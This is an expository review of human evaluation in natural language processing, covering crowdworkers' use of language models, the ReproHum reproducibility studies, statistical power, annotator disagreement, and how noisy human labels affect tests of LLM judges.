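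The choice of platform makes a large difference to how many participants use a language model to answer. Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of model use, such as pasted text, in the written answers. They estimate that under 10% of participants on Prolific used a model, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They found no use on Prolific when they asked people to avoid AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced model use but also lowered the quality of the answers. Each version of the survey had only about 50 participants, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model.

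*Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* reports a test using 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should tend to disagree with the other, and on Prolific and another platform this was true of most pairs. On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs had a positive correlation, even after the usual attention checks. Gillick and Liu, Karpinska and colleagues, and Clark and colleagues all recruited there, so some of the failings they found may be due to the platform rather than to the raters' lack of expertise.

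The newest estimate, from October 2026, is much lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time. About 68% of the workers had done so at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

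This is better evidence than earlier studies had, because the researchers could see the conversations instead of guessing from the style of an answer. The rate may still be too low, since 76.5% of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, where not everyone uses ChatGPT every week. The study doesn't give a separate rate for evaluating generated text, and its results don't apply to Mechanical Turk.

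Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen answers written by language models. Most of the signs they relied on were features of writing style, which don't help when the answer is a number. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers, but Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions. Workers who used AI almost always got paid, even in the 60 cases where the instructions had clearly prohibited it.

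Even if few annotators copy a chatbot's ratings on average, the effect on a small study can be serious. If a summary has three annotators and one of them does this, a third of its supposedly human ratings come from a model. If researchers then use those ratings to test an LLM judge, they are partly comparing it with another language model, and its agreement with humans may look higher than it is.

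## Do human evaluations give the same result when repeated?

Repeating an evaluation with new annotators shows how much its result depended on who took part. Researchers seldom do this because repeats cost money and bring little credit. ReproHum, a UK-funded project with about 20 partner laboratories, set out to test systematically which features of an evaluation make its result repeatable. It planned to have two laboratories repeat each of a set of published evaluations, first unchanged and then with more annotators or a simpler task.

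### Finding studies to repeat

The project struggled to find suitable studies, as Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*. They searched the ACL conference and the journal TACL, two leading venues for language processing, for papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They found 177 and set aside 61, mostly because these contained no new human evaluation, and in a few cases because repeating the study would have cost more than $2,000 or needed specialists such as doctors.

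Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers provided enough public information to repeat their evaluations. In 59 of them it was unclear how many people had taken part, and in 37 it was unclear what kind of people they were. The team therefore emailed the researchers behind all 116.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| No reply | 71 |
| Replied, but couldn't send the texts or the form that annotators had seen | 16 |
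| Correspondence stalled | 8 |
| Unsuitable after all | 1 |
| Sent material, but gaps remained | 5 |
| Sent everything the team asked for | 15 |

Only 13% of the 116 papers reached the last row, and most of those took several rounds of questions. When authors replied but their paper still fell short, it was usually because they had been graduate students, had since moved on, and hadn't kept the files. Some companies wouldn't release theirs. The "expert annotators" reported in a few papers turned out to be graduate students or colleagues.

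Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, checked the 5% estimate on 20 papers drawn at random from a larger pool. Only one had made both the evaluated texts and the evaluation form public. A study that nobody can repeat may still have been sound, but readers can't confirm this by running it again.

### Flaws in the chosen studies

The team picked six experiments to repeat and soon found flaws in five of them. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) later reported flaws in all six.

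Some were programming errors. In one experiment, annotators marked errors in texts, but the program that counted the marks kept only the last one in each sentence. Another experiment's published script loaded one system's output twice and left out another's. The authors said they introduced this mistake when they documented the code afterwards, but anyone who used the script to repeat the experiment would have run the wrong one.

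Others came from the way researchers collected or reported answers. On one form, annotators had to type the scores for all the sentences in a text as a comma-separated list, and some entered only two scores for three sentences. One paper reported 50 items in each of two conditions when there were 50 in total.

The most worrying flaws are in how researchers chose which answers to discard. In one case they kept only the annotations of the participant they considered most experienced. In a seventh experiment, outside the six, they dropped any score further from the median than a typical deviation. Suppose four annotators score a sentence's fluency as 1, 1, 2 and 0. The rule removes the 2 and the 0 and leaves two identical scores, so agreement looks perfect although the annotators disagreed.

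Thomson and colleagues don't show how many of these flaws changed a ranking, and a misreported number of items probably didn't. Six experiments are also a small sample, but they came from researchers who had kept their files and were willing to share them, so there is little reason to expect fewer flaws in other experiments.

The ReproHum team changed its plan as a result. To avoid reproducing the original's mistakes, it now corrects and standardises an experiment before two laboratories run it, and compares the two new runs with each other.

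### How close is a repeat to the original?

Laboratories reported their repeats through ReproNLP, a yearly shared task. It measures the similarity of two studies in three main ways.

The coefficient of variation, written CV*, measures how close the scores for one system are:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / m,

where n is the number of studies, m is the mean of their scores, and s is their standard deviation, corrected for the small number of studies. The calculation first shifts the scale so that it starts at 0. In one study, annotators rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. A system scored 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in a repeat, which become 3.71 and 2.85. The difference is 0.86, the mean is 3.28, and CV* is 26. With only two studies, CV* is almost exactly the difference as a percentage of the mean. The organisers call values up to about 10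 good, those from 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

The second measure is the correlation between the two studies' scores. In the readability study it was 0.99, because the new annotators were stricter with every system. The third measure is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both studies, which was three out of three. This measure is usually the one that matters to a reader who wants to know which system is better.

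The table combines the partner laboratories' results from *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). Where two laboratories repeated a study, CV* covers the original scores and both repeats, and the last column gives a figure for each repeat.

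| What annotators judged | Year | CV* | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of texts written from data | 2024 | 3 | 12/15 |
| Ease of understanding simplified medical texts | 2024 | 6 | 6/6 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases | 2024 | 6 | 6/6, 6/6 |
| Social acceptability of statements about headlines | 2024 | 10 | 2/3 |
| Fluency of generated text | 2024 | 22 | 2/4, 2/4 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2024 | 27 | 3/3, 3/3 |
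| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 2024 | 28 | 3/3, 1/3 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 2024 | 56 | 12/21, 18/21 |
| Number of repetitions in texts written from data | 2024 | 150 | 11/15 |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 2025 | 1 | 6/6 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases (a different study) | 2025 | 4 | 6/6, 6/6 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 2025 | 26 | 3/3 |
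| Meaning kept after a change of style | 2025 | 30 | 6/15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 2025 | 34 | 1/1, 0/1 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2025 | 59 | 1/3 |

Every pair of systems kept its original order in 11 of the 22 repeats. Across all the repeats, 116 of 154 pairs (75%) did, compared with about half expected by chance. But a reversed pair doesn't always contradict the original study, because many of these systems were nearly tied in it.

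Two repeats of the same study can also differ. Another team had already repeated the readability study in 2024 and got scores much closer to the original ones, with a CV* of 5 instead of 26. Both repeats kept the original order.

CV* needs careful interpretation. With two studies it can't exceed about 199, and it reaches that value whenever one study counts no repetitions and the other counts any. This is why counting repetitions looks so bad in the table, even though the correlation between the two sets of counts was 0.99. CV* also depends on the direction of the scale. In the study of overall quality, where 1 was the best rank, one summariser had an average rank of 1.38 in the original and 1.27 in a repeat. These figures give a CV* of 34, but it would have been 16 if the researchers had numbered the better summary 2 instead of 1.

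Across three years of results, Belz and colleagues found lower CV* values when annotators compared systems than when they rated them one at a time (16 against 23 on average). Part of this difference is arithmetic, because in best-worst scaling every "best" comes with a "worst", so the systems' scores always average zero and a generous group of annotators can't raise them all. In the two paraphrase studies and the study of summaries in another language, every pair of systems also stayed in the same order when the evaluation was repeated, which is better evidence that comparison works.

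Results also tended to be closer when more annotators took part. Of the 14 results from studies with seven or more, 13 had a CV* below 23. Many of these studies also used comparisons or offered few possible answers, so the causes are hard to separate.

For the studies where a repeat contradicted the original, the 2025 organisers also asked language models to do the annotators' task. In the study of factual errors, the models ranked the three systems in the same order as the original annotators had. The new annotators had found errors at similar rates for all three systems, in 51% to 57% of definitions. Belz and colleagues conclude that the original result is more likely to be right, and stress that the repeat may simply have drawn unusual annotators. The models' agreement with the original is weak evidence if the human evaluation is meant to test language models as judges, because the models'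 judgements would then help set the standard they are tested against.

### One evaluation with six groups of annotators

In the 2021 study of meeting summaries, Feng and colleagues used a language model to mark keywords, repetition and changes of topic in meeting transcripts. They tested whether these notes helped an older summariser, PGN. Four annotators, all Chinese PhD students who specialised in text generation or summarisation, rated the informativeness of summaries of ten meetings from 1 to 5.

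Lango, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0043-4*, repeated the evaluation four times with the same ten meetings and four new annotators each time. The first group were PhD students with no background in computer science. The other three had at least a bachelor's degree in the field but no special knowledge of language processing. Each person had to read almost 65,000 words of transcripts and summaries, which took an estimated eight hours. A laboratory at Bielefeld University ran a fifth repeat, and Belz and Thomson report its scores. The table leaves out two versions of PGN.

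| Summary by | Original | PhD students | Chinese speakers | English speakers | Chinese speakers, all questions | Bielefeld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.70 | 4.60 | 4.65 | 4.70 | 4.68 | 2.40 |
| HMNet, a rival system | 3.52 | 2.68 | 2.23 | 2.90 | 3.08 | 2.20 |
| PGN with all notes | 3.33 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.52 |
| PGN with repetition marked | 3.15 | 1.90 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.53 | 3.00 |
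| PGN without notes | 2.92 | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.18 |

"All questions" means that the group also judged conciseness, coverage and overall quality, as the original annotators had. The other groups judged only informativeness.

In all four of Lango and colleagues' repeats, the human-written summaries came first, HMNet second and plain PGN last (once in a tie). The order of the versions with notes changed from one repeat to the next. New annotators, whatever their first language, scored the automatic summaries much lower than the original annotators did, usually by more than a point. Lango and colleagues think the most likely cause is the original annotators' background in language processing, but add that ChatGPT, which appeared after the original study, may have raised people's expectations. Agreement between annotators fell from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 in the original study to between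 0.05 and 0.20.

Unlike everyone else, the Bielefeld annotators preferred two versions of PGN to the summaries written by a person. Their scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the original scores, compared with 0.99 for Lango and colleagues' PhD students.

Whether the original finding was reproduced depends on whether the improvement has to be statistically significant. Adding all the notes raised PGN's score by 0.41 points in the original and by 0.32, 0.05, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.34 in the repeats, so every group, including Bielefeld's, saw an improvement. But Lango and colleagues found no significant difference between PGN with and without notes in any of their four repeats. With only ten meetings, they found no significant difference even between HMNet and the person.

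The five repeats together are better evidence that the notes help than any one of them alone. They show that different people see an improvement in these summaries, but because all five used the same ten meetings, they don't show whether the notes would help with other meetings.

Repeats of other summarisation studies are similarly hard to interpret. In *A Reproduction Study of the Human Evaluation of Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization Models*, Gao, Ruan and Wan confirmed four of a study's six conclusions. In *Challenges in Reproducing Human Evaluation Results for Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization*, Ito, Fang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the statistical results of a study on the same task, but found nothing that contradicted it. Mille and Lorandi (2025), in *ReproHum #0729-04*, ranked two summarisers in the same order as the original study, which would happen half the time by chance.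 They took the low agreement and the large variation in scores as signs of poor reproducibility.

### What recent papers report

Papers from 2024 and 2025 still leave out much of what someone would need to repeat their human evaluations. Mei and colleagues checked 284 of them for 20 items, such as the guidelines, the number of annotators and their pay. Not every item applies to every study, and they expected most papers to report 15 or 16, but the median was 7, and only five papers reported more than 13.

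| Item | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Criteria judged | 98% |
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Guidelines for annotators | about 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Annotators' pay | 29% |
| Limitations of the evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

These figures are generous because a paper got credit for reporting anything about an item. A paper can also name its criteria without defining them, and papers use terms such as "fluency" to mean many different things.

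The figures are approximate too. When the reviewers tested their own agreement on five papers, kappa was 0.51 for yes/no questions. The paper also reports its agreement inconsistently. Its methods section gives kappas of 0.46 and 0.52 for multiple-choice questions, but a paragraph it offers as a model of good reporting gives 0.25 to 0.3.

Reporting may have improved on one item, the number of annotators. It was unclear in about half of ReproHum's papers from 2018 to 2022 but missing from only 23% of these newer ones, though the comparison is rough because the two samples cover different kinds of paper. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in papers that used human judgements to test an LLM judge, where errors in the human data also distort the assessment of the LLM.

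### How many judgements does a study need?

The median study in the review used three annotators and 170 texts. That is enough only if it gives the study the power to detect a real difference.

Suppose readers prefer system A to system B 60% of the time. A study collects independent choices between the two, without ties, and tests whether A's share differs from 50%. The number of choices needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level is roughly

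n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²,

where p is the true preference, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For p = 0.6, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39 and the bottom is 0.1, so the study needs about 195 choices. If the true preference is only 55 to 45, it needs about 780. Halving the lead makes the required study four times as large.

With 170 independent choices, a study has about 75% power to detect a 60–40 preference but only about 25% power to detect a 55–45 one. If a study with 25% power finds a significant difference that is real, an identical repeat will miss it three times out of four, even with no mistakes in either study.

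Small studies also overestimate the differences they find. With 50 choices, system A has to win at least 33, or 66%, before its lead is significant. If the true preference for A is 60%, any study of that size that reports a significant win for A has overestimated that preference, and a repeat will probably give a smaller lead.

The calculation assumes independent judgements, but several people judging the same pair of texts tend to give similar answers. If k people judge each item and the correlation between their answers is r, then N judgements are worth about

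N / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Three people judging 65 items give 195 judgements. With a correlation of 0.3, these are worth 195 / 1.6, or about 122. The study would need about 104 items, with 312 judgements, to be worth 195. For the same number of judgements, it is therefore usually better to add items than to have more people judge each one.

Rating more items doesn't make up for having few annotators, because averaging doesn't remove tastes they share. New annotators may well reverse the result, as the Bielefeld group did for the summaries written by a person.

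In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card and colleagues warned that human rating studies with the most common design were too small to detect the small differences between models that researchers often look for. Liu and colleagues' estimates for summarisation support the same conclusion.

A contest such as WMT has to rank many systems at once, so it needs more statistical power than a comparison of two systems does. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley and colleagues studied how likely two runs of an MQM evaluation are to rank translation systems consistently. They recommend giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same annotator, so that differences in annotators' strictness cancel out.

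Researchers often estimate stability by drawing random subsets from one set of annotations, as Zouhar and colleagues did for contrastive ESA. This shows whether there are enough items, but it can't show how other people would judge them, because the subsets come from the same annotators. A stronger test is to collect a second set of judgements, as in the original ESA study and Ji and colleagues' study of chatbots.

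### Datasheets, plans and checks

Better records would make repeats easier. HEDS, the Human Evaluation Datasheet that Shimorina and Belz designed, asks researchers to record details such as how many people judged each text, which answers they could choose from, and exactly which criterion they judged. ReproHum's laboratories complete one before each repeat and then follow it. But Belz and colleagues found that authors can answer every question so generally that others still misread the answers. They suggest asking someone outside the project to fill in the form from the paper and seeing where that person gets stuck.

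A datasheet can describe a bad decision without preventing it. Pre-registration, in which researchers record their plan before they collect data, is meant to prevent some of those decisions. The plan can fix the number of judgements and the rule for excluding annotators before anyone knows which choice would favour the new system. It also helps outsiders tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. In one experiment that Thomson and colleagues examined, the researchers hadn't shuffled the texts between participants, although their files suggested that they had considered it. Without a plan, nobody could tell whether the omission was deliberate.

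Neither method would have caught the program that lost error marks. To catch such bugs, Thomson and colleagues recommend running a small trial and having a second researcher review the code or write a separate version. Menus of permitted scores would have prevented the faulty lists of numbers. A shared annotation tool could include these menus, along with shuffling and attention checks, so that each team wouldn't have to program them itself. Any faults in the tool would affect every study that used it, but many more people could notice them.

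Many conferences already require authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. Mei and colleagues object that authors fill these in themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers. The organisers of ReproNLP agree that papers still lack essential information despite the checklists. A reviewer could at least take a minute or two to confirm that the guidelines are where the authors said they were. Software could help, but when Mei and colleagues used a language model to extract the same information from papers, they reported its answers only for questions on which it was more than 75% accurate. That level of accuracy may be enough to prompt a reviewer to look, but not to reject a paper.

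Publishing the annotators' raw answers allows a much stronger check. Thomson and colleagues discovered the rule that discarded disagreeing scores only because they tried to recalculate a paper's results and got different numbers. In the study of fact-checking explanations, both repeating laboratories recalculated the original averages from the raw answers and got figures that differed from the published ones and from each other. Thomson and colleagues also cite a review of medical trials submitted to one journal, which found flaws in 44% of those that supplied data on individual patients and 2% of those that didn't. The two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, but readers can't find errors in unreleased data.

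Independent repeats may become rarer. ReproHum's funding ended in 2024, and the organisers expect the 2025 edition of ReproNLP to be the last. Belz and colleagues recommend that researchers test whether a new evaluation method is reproducible before using it in a full study. A team that can't afford this could split its annotators into two groups and publish each group's ranking. This would add little to the cost, but any fault in the instructions, the form or the code would still affect both groups.

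## When judges disagree, what counts as the right answer?

New annotators may contradict the original ones because someone made mistakes or because the two groups want different things from a text. Researchers try to reduce disagreement when they suspect mistakes, but try to preserve it when they suspect real differences between readers.

### Error or information

If each text has a true score, annotators miss it because they are careless, untrained or confused by the instructions. Training, clearer guidelines and averaging over more people often help. Novikova and colleagues raised agreement about the same sentences just by changing how they asked the questions, so the disagreement was not all a matter of taste.

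Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, argue that some disagreement will always remain. They studied how people judged automatically generated questions and found that the judges disagreed because of "ineliminable factors". They also warn that developers who focus too much on agreement may reward text that is less like natural human language.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue more broadly for treating disagreement as information. A majority vote discards the minority's answers, and a lone dissenter may be the best informed. Suppose three people judge a translation into a regional dialect and only one speaks it. If she marks a phrase as insulting and the others see nothing wrong, a majority vote discards the only answer based on knowledge of the dialect.

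Taken too far, this view would excuse careless work, since any odd answer could count as a perspective. Fleisig and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out annotators who contradict themselves, rather than those who disagree with others. Researchers can also include control items whose answers nobody could reasonably dispute.

### Telling them apart

Two checks help distinguish mistakes from real differences. Researchers can test whether annotators give the same answers when they see the same items again after a delay. An annotator whose answers change at random has no settled view to preserve. Researchers can also ask annotators to explain their answers to one another. Annotators usually correct a mistake once someone points it out, so a disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect a preference. The table shows what these checks would probably find in three cases.

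| Disagreement | Do annotators repeat their answers? | Does discussion resolve it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed mistranslation | Often not | Yes | Correct the label |
| A disputed inference | Usually | Only once researchers set a rule | State the rule or add a label for doubtful cases |
| A preference for brevity | Usually | No | Keep both answers |

If a translation turns *Dienstag* (Tuesday) into "Thursday", an annotator who overlooked the error may notice it on a second reading, and nobody will defend "Thursday" once a colleague has pointed it out. But annotators can also repeat a mistake. The German *halb drei* means half past two, and someone who thinks it means half past three will reject the correct translation every time until they discuss it or check a dictionary.

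An article says only that a busy bridge will close for a year. Two annotators may disagree about whether it supports the claim that commuters face "a year of delays", and each may give the same answer again a week later. Discussion would show that they understood the article in the same way but had different ideas of what counts as support. Fleisig and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive annotation, in which people apply the researchers' rules, and descriptive annotation, in which they give their own opinions. A prescriptive rule would make the two annotators agree, but it wouldn't show that either had been wrong before the rule existed.

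Answers to such questions can also depend on what annotators think the consequences will be. In a 2023 study that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned. Similarly, an annotator who knows that one unsupported claim will fail a whole summary might accept an inference that they would otherwise mark as unsupported.

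For the third case, imagine two accurate summaries of the council's decision, one of 40 words and one of 120. A reader who only wants the result prefers the short one, and a reader who has to plan a new route to work prefers the long one. They can understand each other and still disagree. Recording their reasons helps, because a better summary might satisfy both, for example by giving the result in the first sentence and the details below.

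Neither check is perfect, because annotators may repeat an answer from memory or give way in a discussion to a more senior or more stubborn colleague.

In a small trial reported in *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019), seven people judged ten generated questions and still disagreed after several rounds of discussion and changes to the guidelines. But some of the differences followed a pattern. Among the three native English speakers, kappa for fluency was below 0.4, yet Goodman and Kruskal's gamma was 1, the maximum. Gamma measures how often two annotators put a pair of items in the same order, leaving out pairs that either annotator rated equally. In a larger collection of 5,822 image descriptions, kappa among three experts was 0.52 and gamma was 0.98. When those experts disagreed, the same person was usually the strictest.

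Amidei and colleagues conclude that such ratings may be reliable despite the low agreement. But gamma tends to be high because it ignores ties. Suppose a lenient annotator calls eight of ten questions fluent and a strict one calls five of those eight fluent. Kappa is 0.4 and gamma is 1. Even if the strict annotator had picked five questions at random, there would be a 22% chance that all five were among the lenient annotator's eight. The trial therefore can't show that the native speakers had stable standards. Amidei and colleagues recommend having annotators repeat their judgements, which would test this directly, but they didn't do so in the trial.

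### How noisy labels affect LLM judges

Errors in human labels also distort tests of automatic metrics and LLM judges. Yang and colleagues found that in 2025, 46% of text generation papers used an LLM judge and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% checked the LLM judge against people, about a third of the papers that used one. Over the six years they studied, 433 papers used both methods, but only 254 compared them. Most of the others applied at least one criterion in both evaluations, so they could have compared the results.

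LLM judges don't seem to be simply replacing people. Yang and colleagues found that papers that used an LLM judge were 28% more likely than others to include human evaluation, after adjusting for year, task and conference.

They also collected the published comparisons from 70 papers by hand. LLM judges' ratings correlated moderately highly with people's on overall quality, but on fluency and coherence the median correlation was about 0.4 or lower, with large differences between papers.

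Some of this weakness may come from random errors in the human scores, which a judge can't predict. If reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality, then

measured correlation = correlation with true quality × √reliability.

The table applies this to annotators whose single ratings have a reliability of 0.3.

| Human score | Reliability | Measured correlation of a perfect judge | Measured correlation of a judge whose true correlation is 0.6 |
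|---|---|---|---|
| One person's rating | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Average of 3 people | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Average of 10 people | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

A measured correlation of 0.4 would mean a true correlation of 0.73 if the human scores were one person's ratings, but only 0.44 if they were averages of ten people's ratings. Readers can't tell which applies unless the paper reports how reliable its human scores are. Noise in those scores can't fully explain the poor results on fluency, however, because Hu and colleagues showed that some older LLM judges wrongly lowered their fluency scores when only the facts had changed.

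Averaging over many texts removes much of the noise, so judges should do better at ranking systems than at scoring single segments. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that LLM judges ranked translation systems best, but older measures that use a reference translation did better on single segments. Noisy labels can't explain why the older measures did better there, because all the measures were tested against the same labels. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

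### Matching people without being right

The same calculation explains how a judge can agree with annotators better than they agree with one another. When ratings have a reliability of 0.3, those of two annotators correlate at only 0.3, because both contain random errors. A perfect judge would correlate at 0.55 with either annotator. But the mediocre judge in the table, with a true correlation of 0.6, reaches 0.33, which is also higher than the correlation between annotators. Agreement between annotators is therefore a low standard when their ratings are noisy.

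*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 language models with human answers in 20 datasets. Where possible, it measured how well a single annotator's ratings matched the combined ratings of all the annotators, a more demanding human baseline. The table gives rank correlations for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

| Material | GPT-4o | Single annotator |
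|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chinese to English translation, 2020 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| English to German translation, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Conversations (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |

On news summaries, GPT-4o's correlation with the combined ratings was 0.59, only slightly below a single annotator's. On conversations, single annotators agreed with the combined ratings about as well as they did on summaries, so GPT-4o's low correlation there is harder to attribute to unreliable labels. Today's models are much stronger than those in this study, but the comparison with a single annotator is still useful.

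All the models matched non-experts' ratings better than experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up easily, though they call this speculative. If they are right, a model judge tested only against crowd workers will look better than it is.

In translation, an LLM judge can match experts' error marks better than another expert does and still be worse at picking the better of two translations. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three experts mark errors in each of 600 English to Russian translations. They compared the third expert and an LLM judge, which combined the output of three models, with the other two experts. The judge's marks matched better, with an F1 of 52.1 out of 100 against the third expert's 45.5. But when the task was to pick the better of two translations by MQM score, the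 judge was right 69.3% of the time and the third expert 75.3%.

A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another and still agree with them very little. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement on which translated segments contained no errors. One model's agreement with people had an F1 of only 0.15, compared with 0.10 between people.

Shared bias is harder to detect. The "true quality" in the formula is whatever the annotators share, including any bias. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and LLM judges may appear to agree because similar biases affect both. If annotators overlook errors in confident answers, as the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study did, an LLM judge that also overlooks them will score well.

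Suppose 20 of 100 confident answers contain an error. Two annotators each find five of these errors, but only one in common, so they agree on 92% of the answers. A judge that approves every answer agrees with each annotator on 95%, although its kappa with each is 0. But kappa would be high for a judge that found the same few errors as the annotators, even if it also missed the same 15 or so.

### Can an LLM replace an annotator?

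Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding whether an LLM can take a person's place:

1. At least three people and the LLM judge the same 50 to 100 items.
2. Researchers set one person aside and check, for each item, whether that person or the LLM is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. They test whether the LLM does as well as that person, allowing it to fall slightly short because it is cheaper. The allowance is 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts and 10 when they are crowd workers.
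4. They repeat this for each person. The LLM passes if it does well enough against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten collections with six models, the best of which were from 2024. In nine of the collections, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The result often depended on the criterion. On the SummEval news summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

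The test works poorly when annotators often disagree. The remaining annotators are then so inconsistent that chance largely decides whether the LLM or the excluded annotator is closer to them. Calderon and colleagues point out that even a good LLM is then less likely to pass, so a failure may reflect the labels rather than the LLM. They see some benefit in this, because researchers can learn from a failure that their guidelines are unclear or their annotators unsuitable.

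Low agreement can also let a useless judge pass. Suppose three people answer yes/no questions by flipping coins, and the LLM does the same. The LLM is no worse than they are, and with 100 items and the allowance for experts it would almost certainly pass. The judge in the earlier example, which approves every answer, would also pass the basic test, though Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for rare labels.

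The newer test in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human answer per item with the LLM's and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls too far. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so an alpha of 0.40 could fall to 0.34. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Unlike the original test, it doesn't require the same people to judge every item, so it also suits crowdsourced labels. They tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations tested, and in 47% when each used its best prompt.

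A judge can pass either test without representing everyone. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer or, for ratings, the average. This is fine for a mistranslation that most annotators notice, but not for a difference in taste. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the short summary and 40% the long one. A judge that always picks the short one agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. A judge that picks at random, in the same 60/40 proportion as the readers, agrees only 52% of the time. Scoring a judge on single answers therefore favours one that never reflects the minority's preference.

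Researchers can run the test separately for different groups of readers, as Omar and colleagues propose, but they have to know which groups matter. Fleisig and colleagues report that demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement between annotators, so it may be better to group readers by what they need a summary for than by age or gender. Researchers can also have the judge predict how readers will split, then compare its prediction with their actual answers. If readers split 60–40, a judge that predicted this would score better than one that predicted everyone would choose the short summary. Researchers can make this comparison only if they have kept each annotator's answer, not just the majority label.
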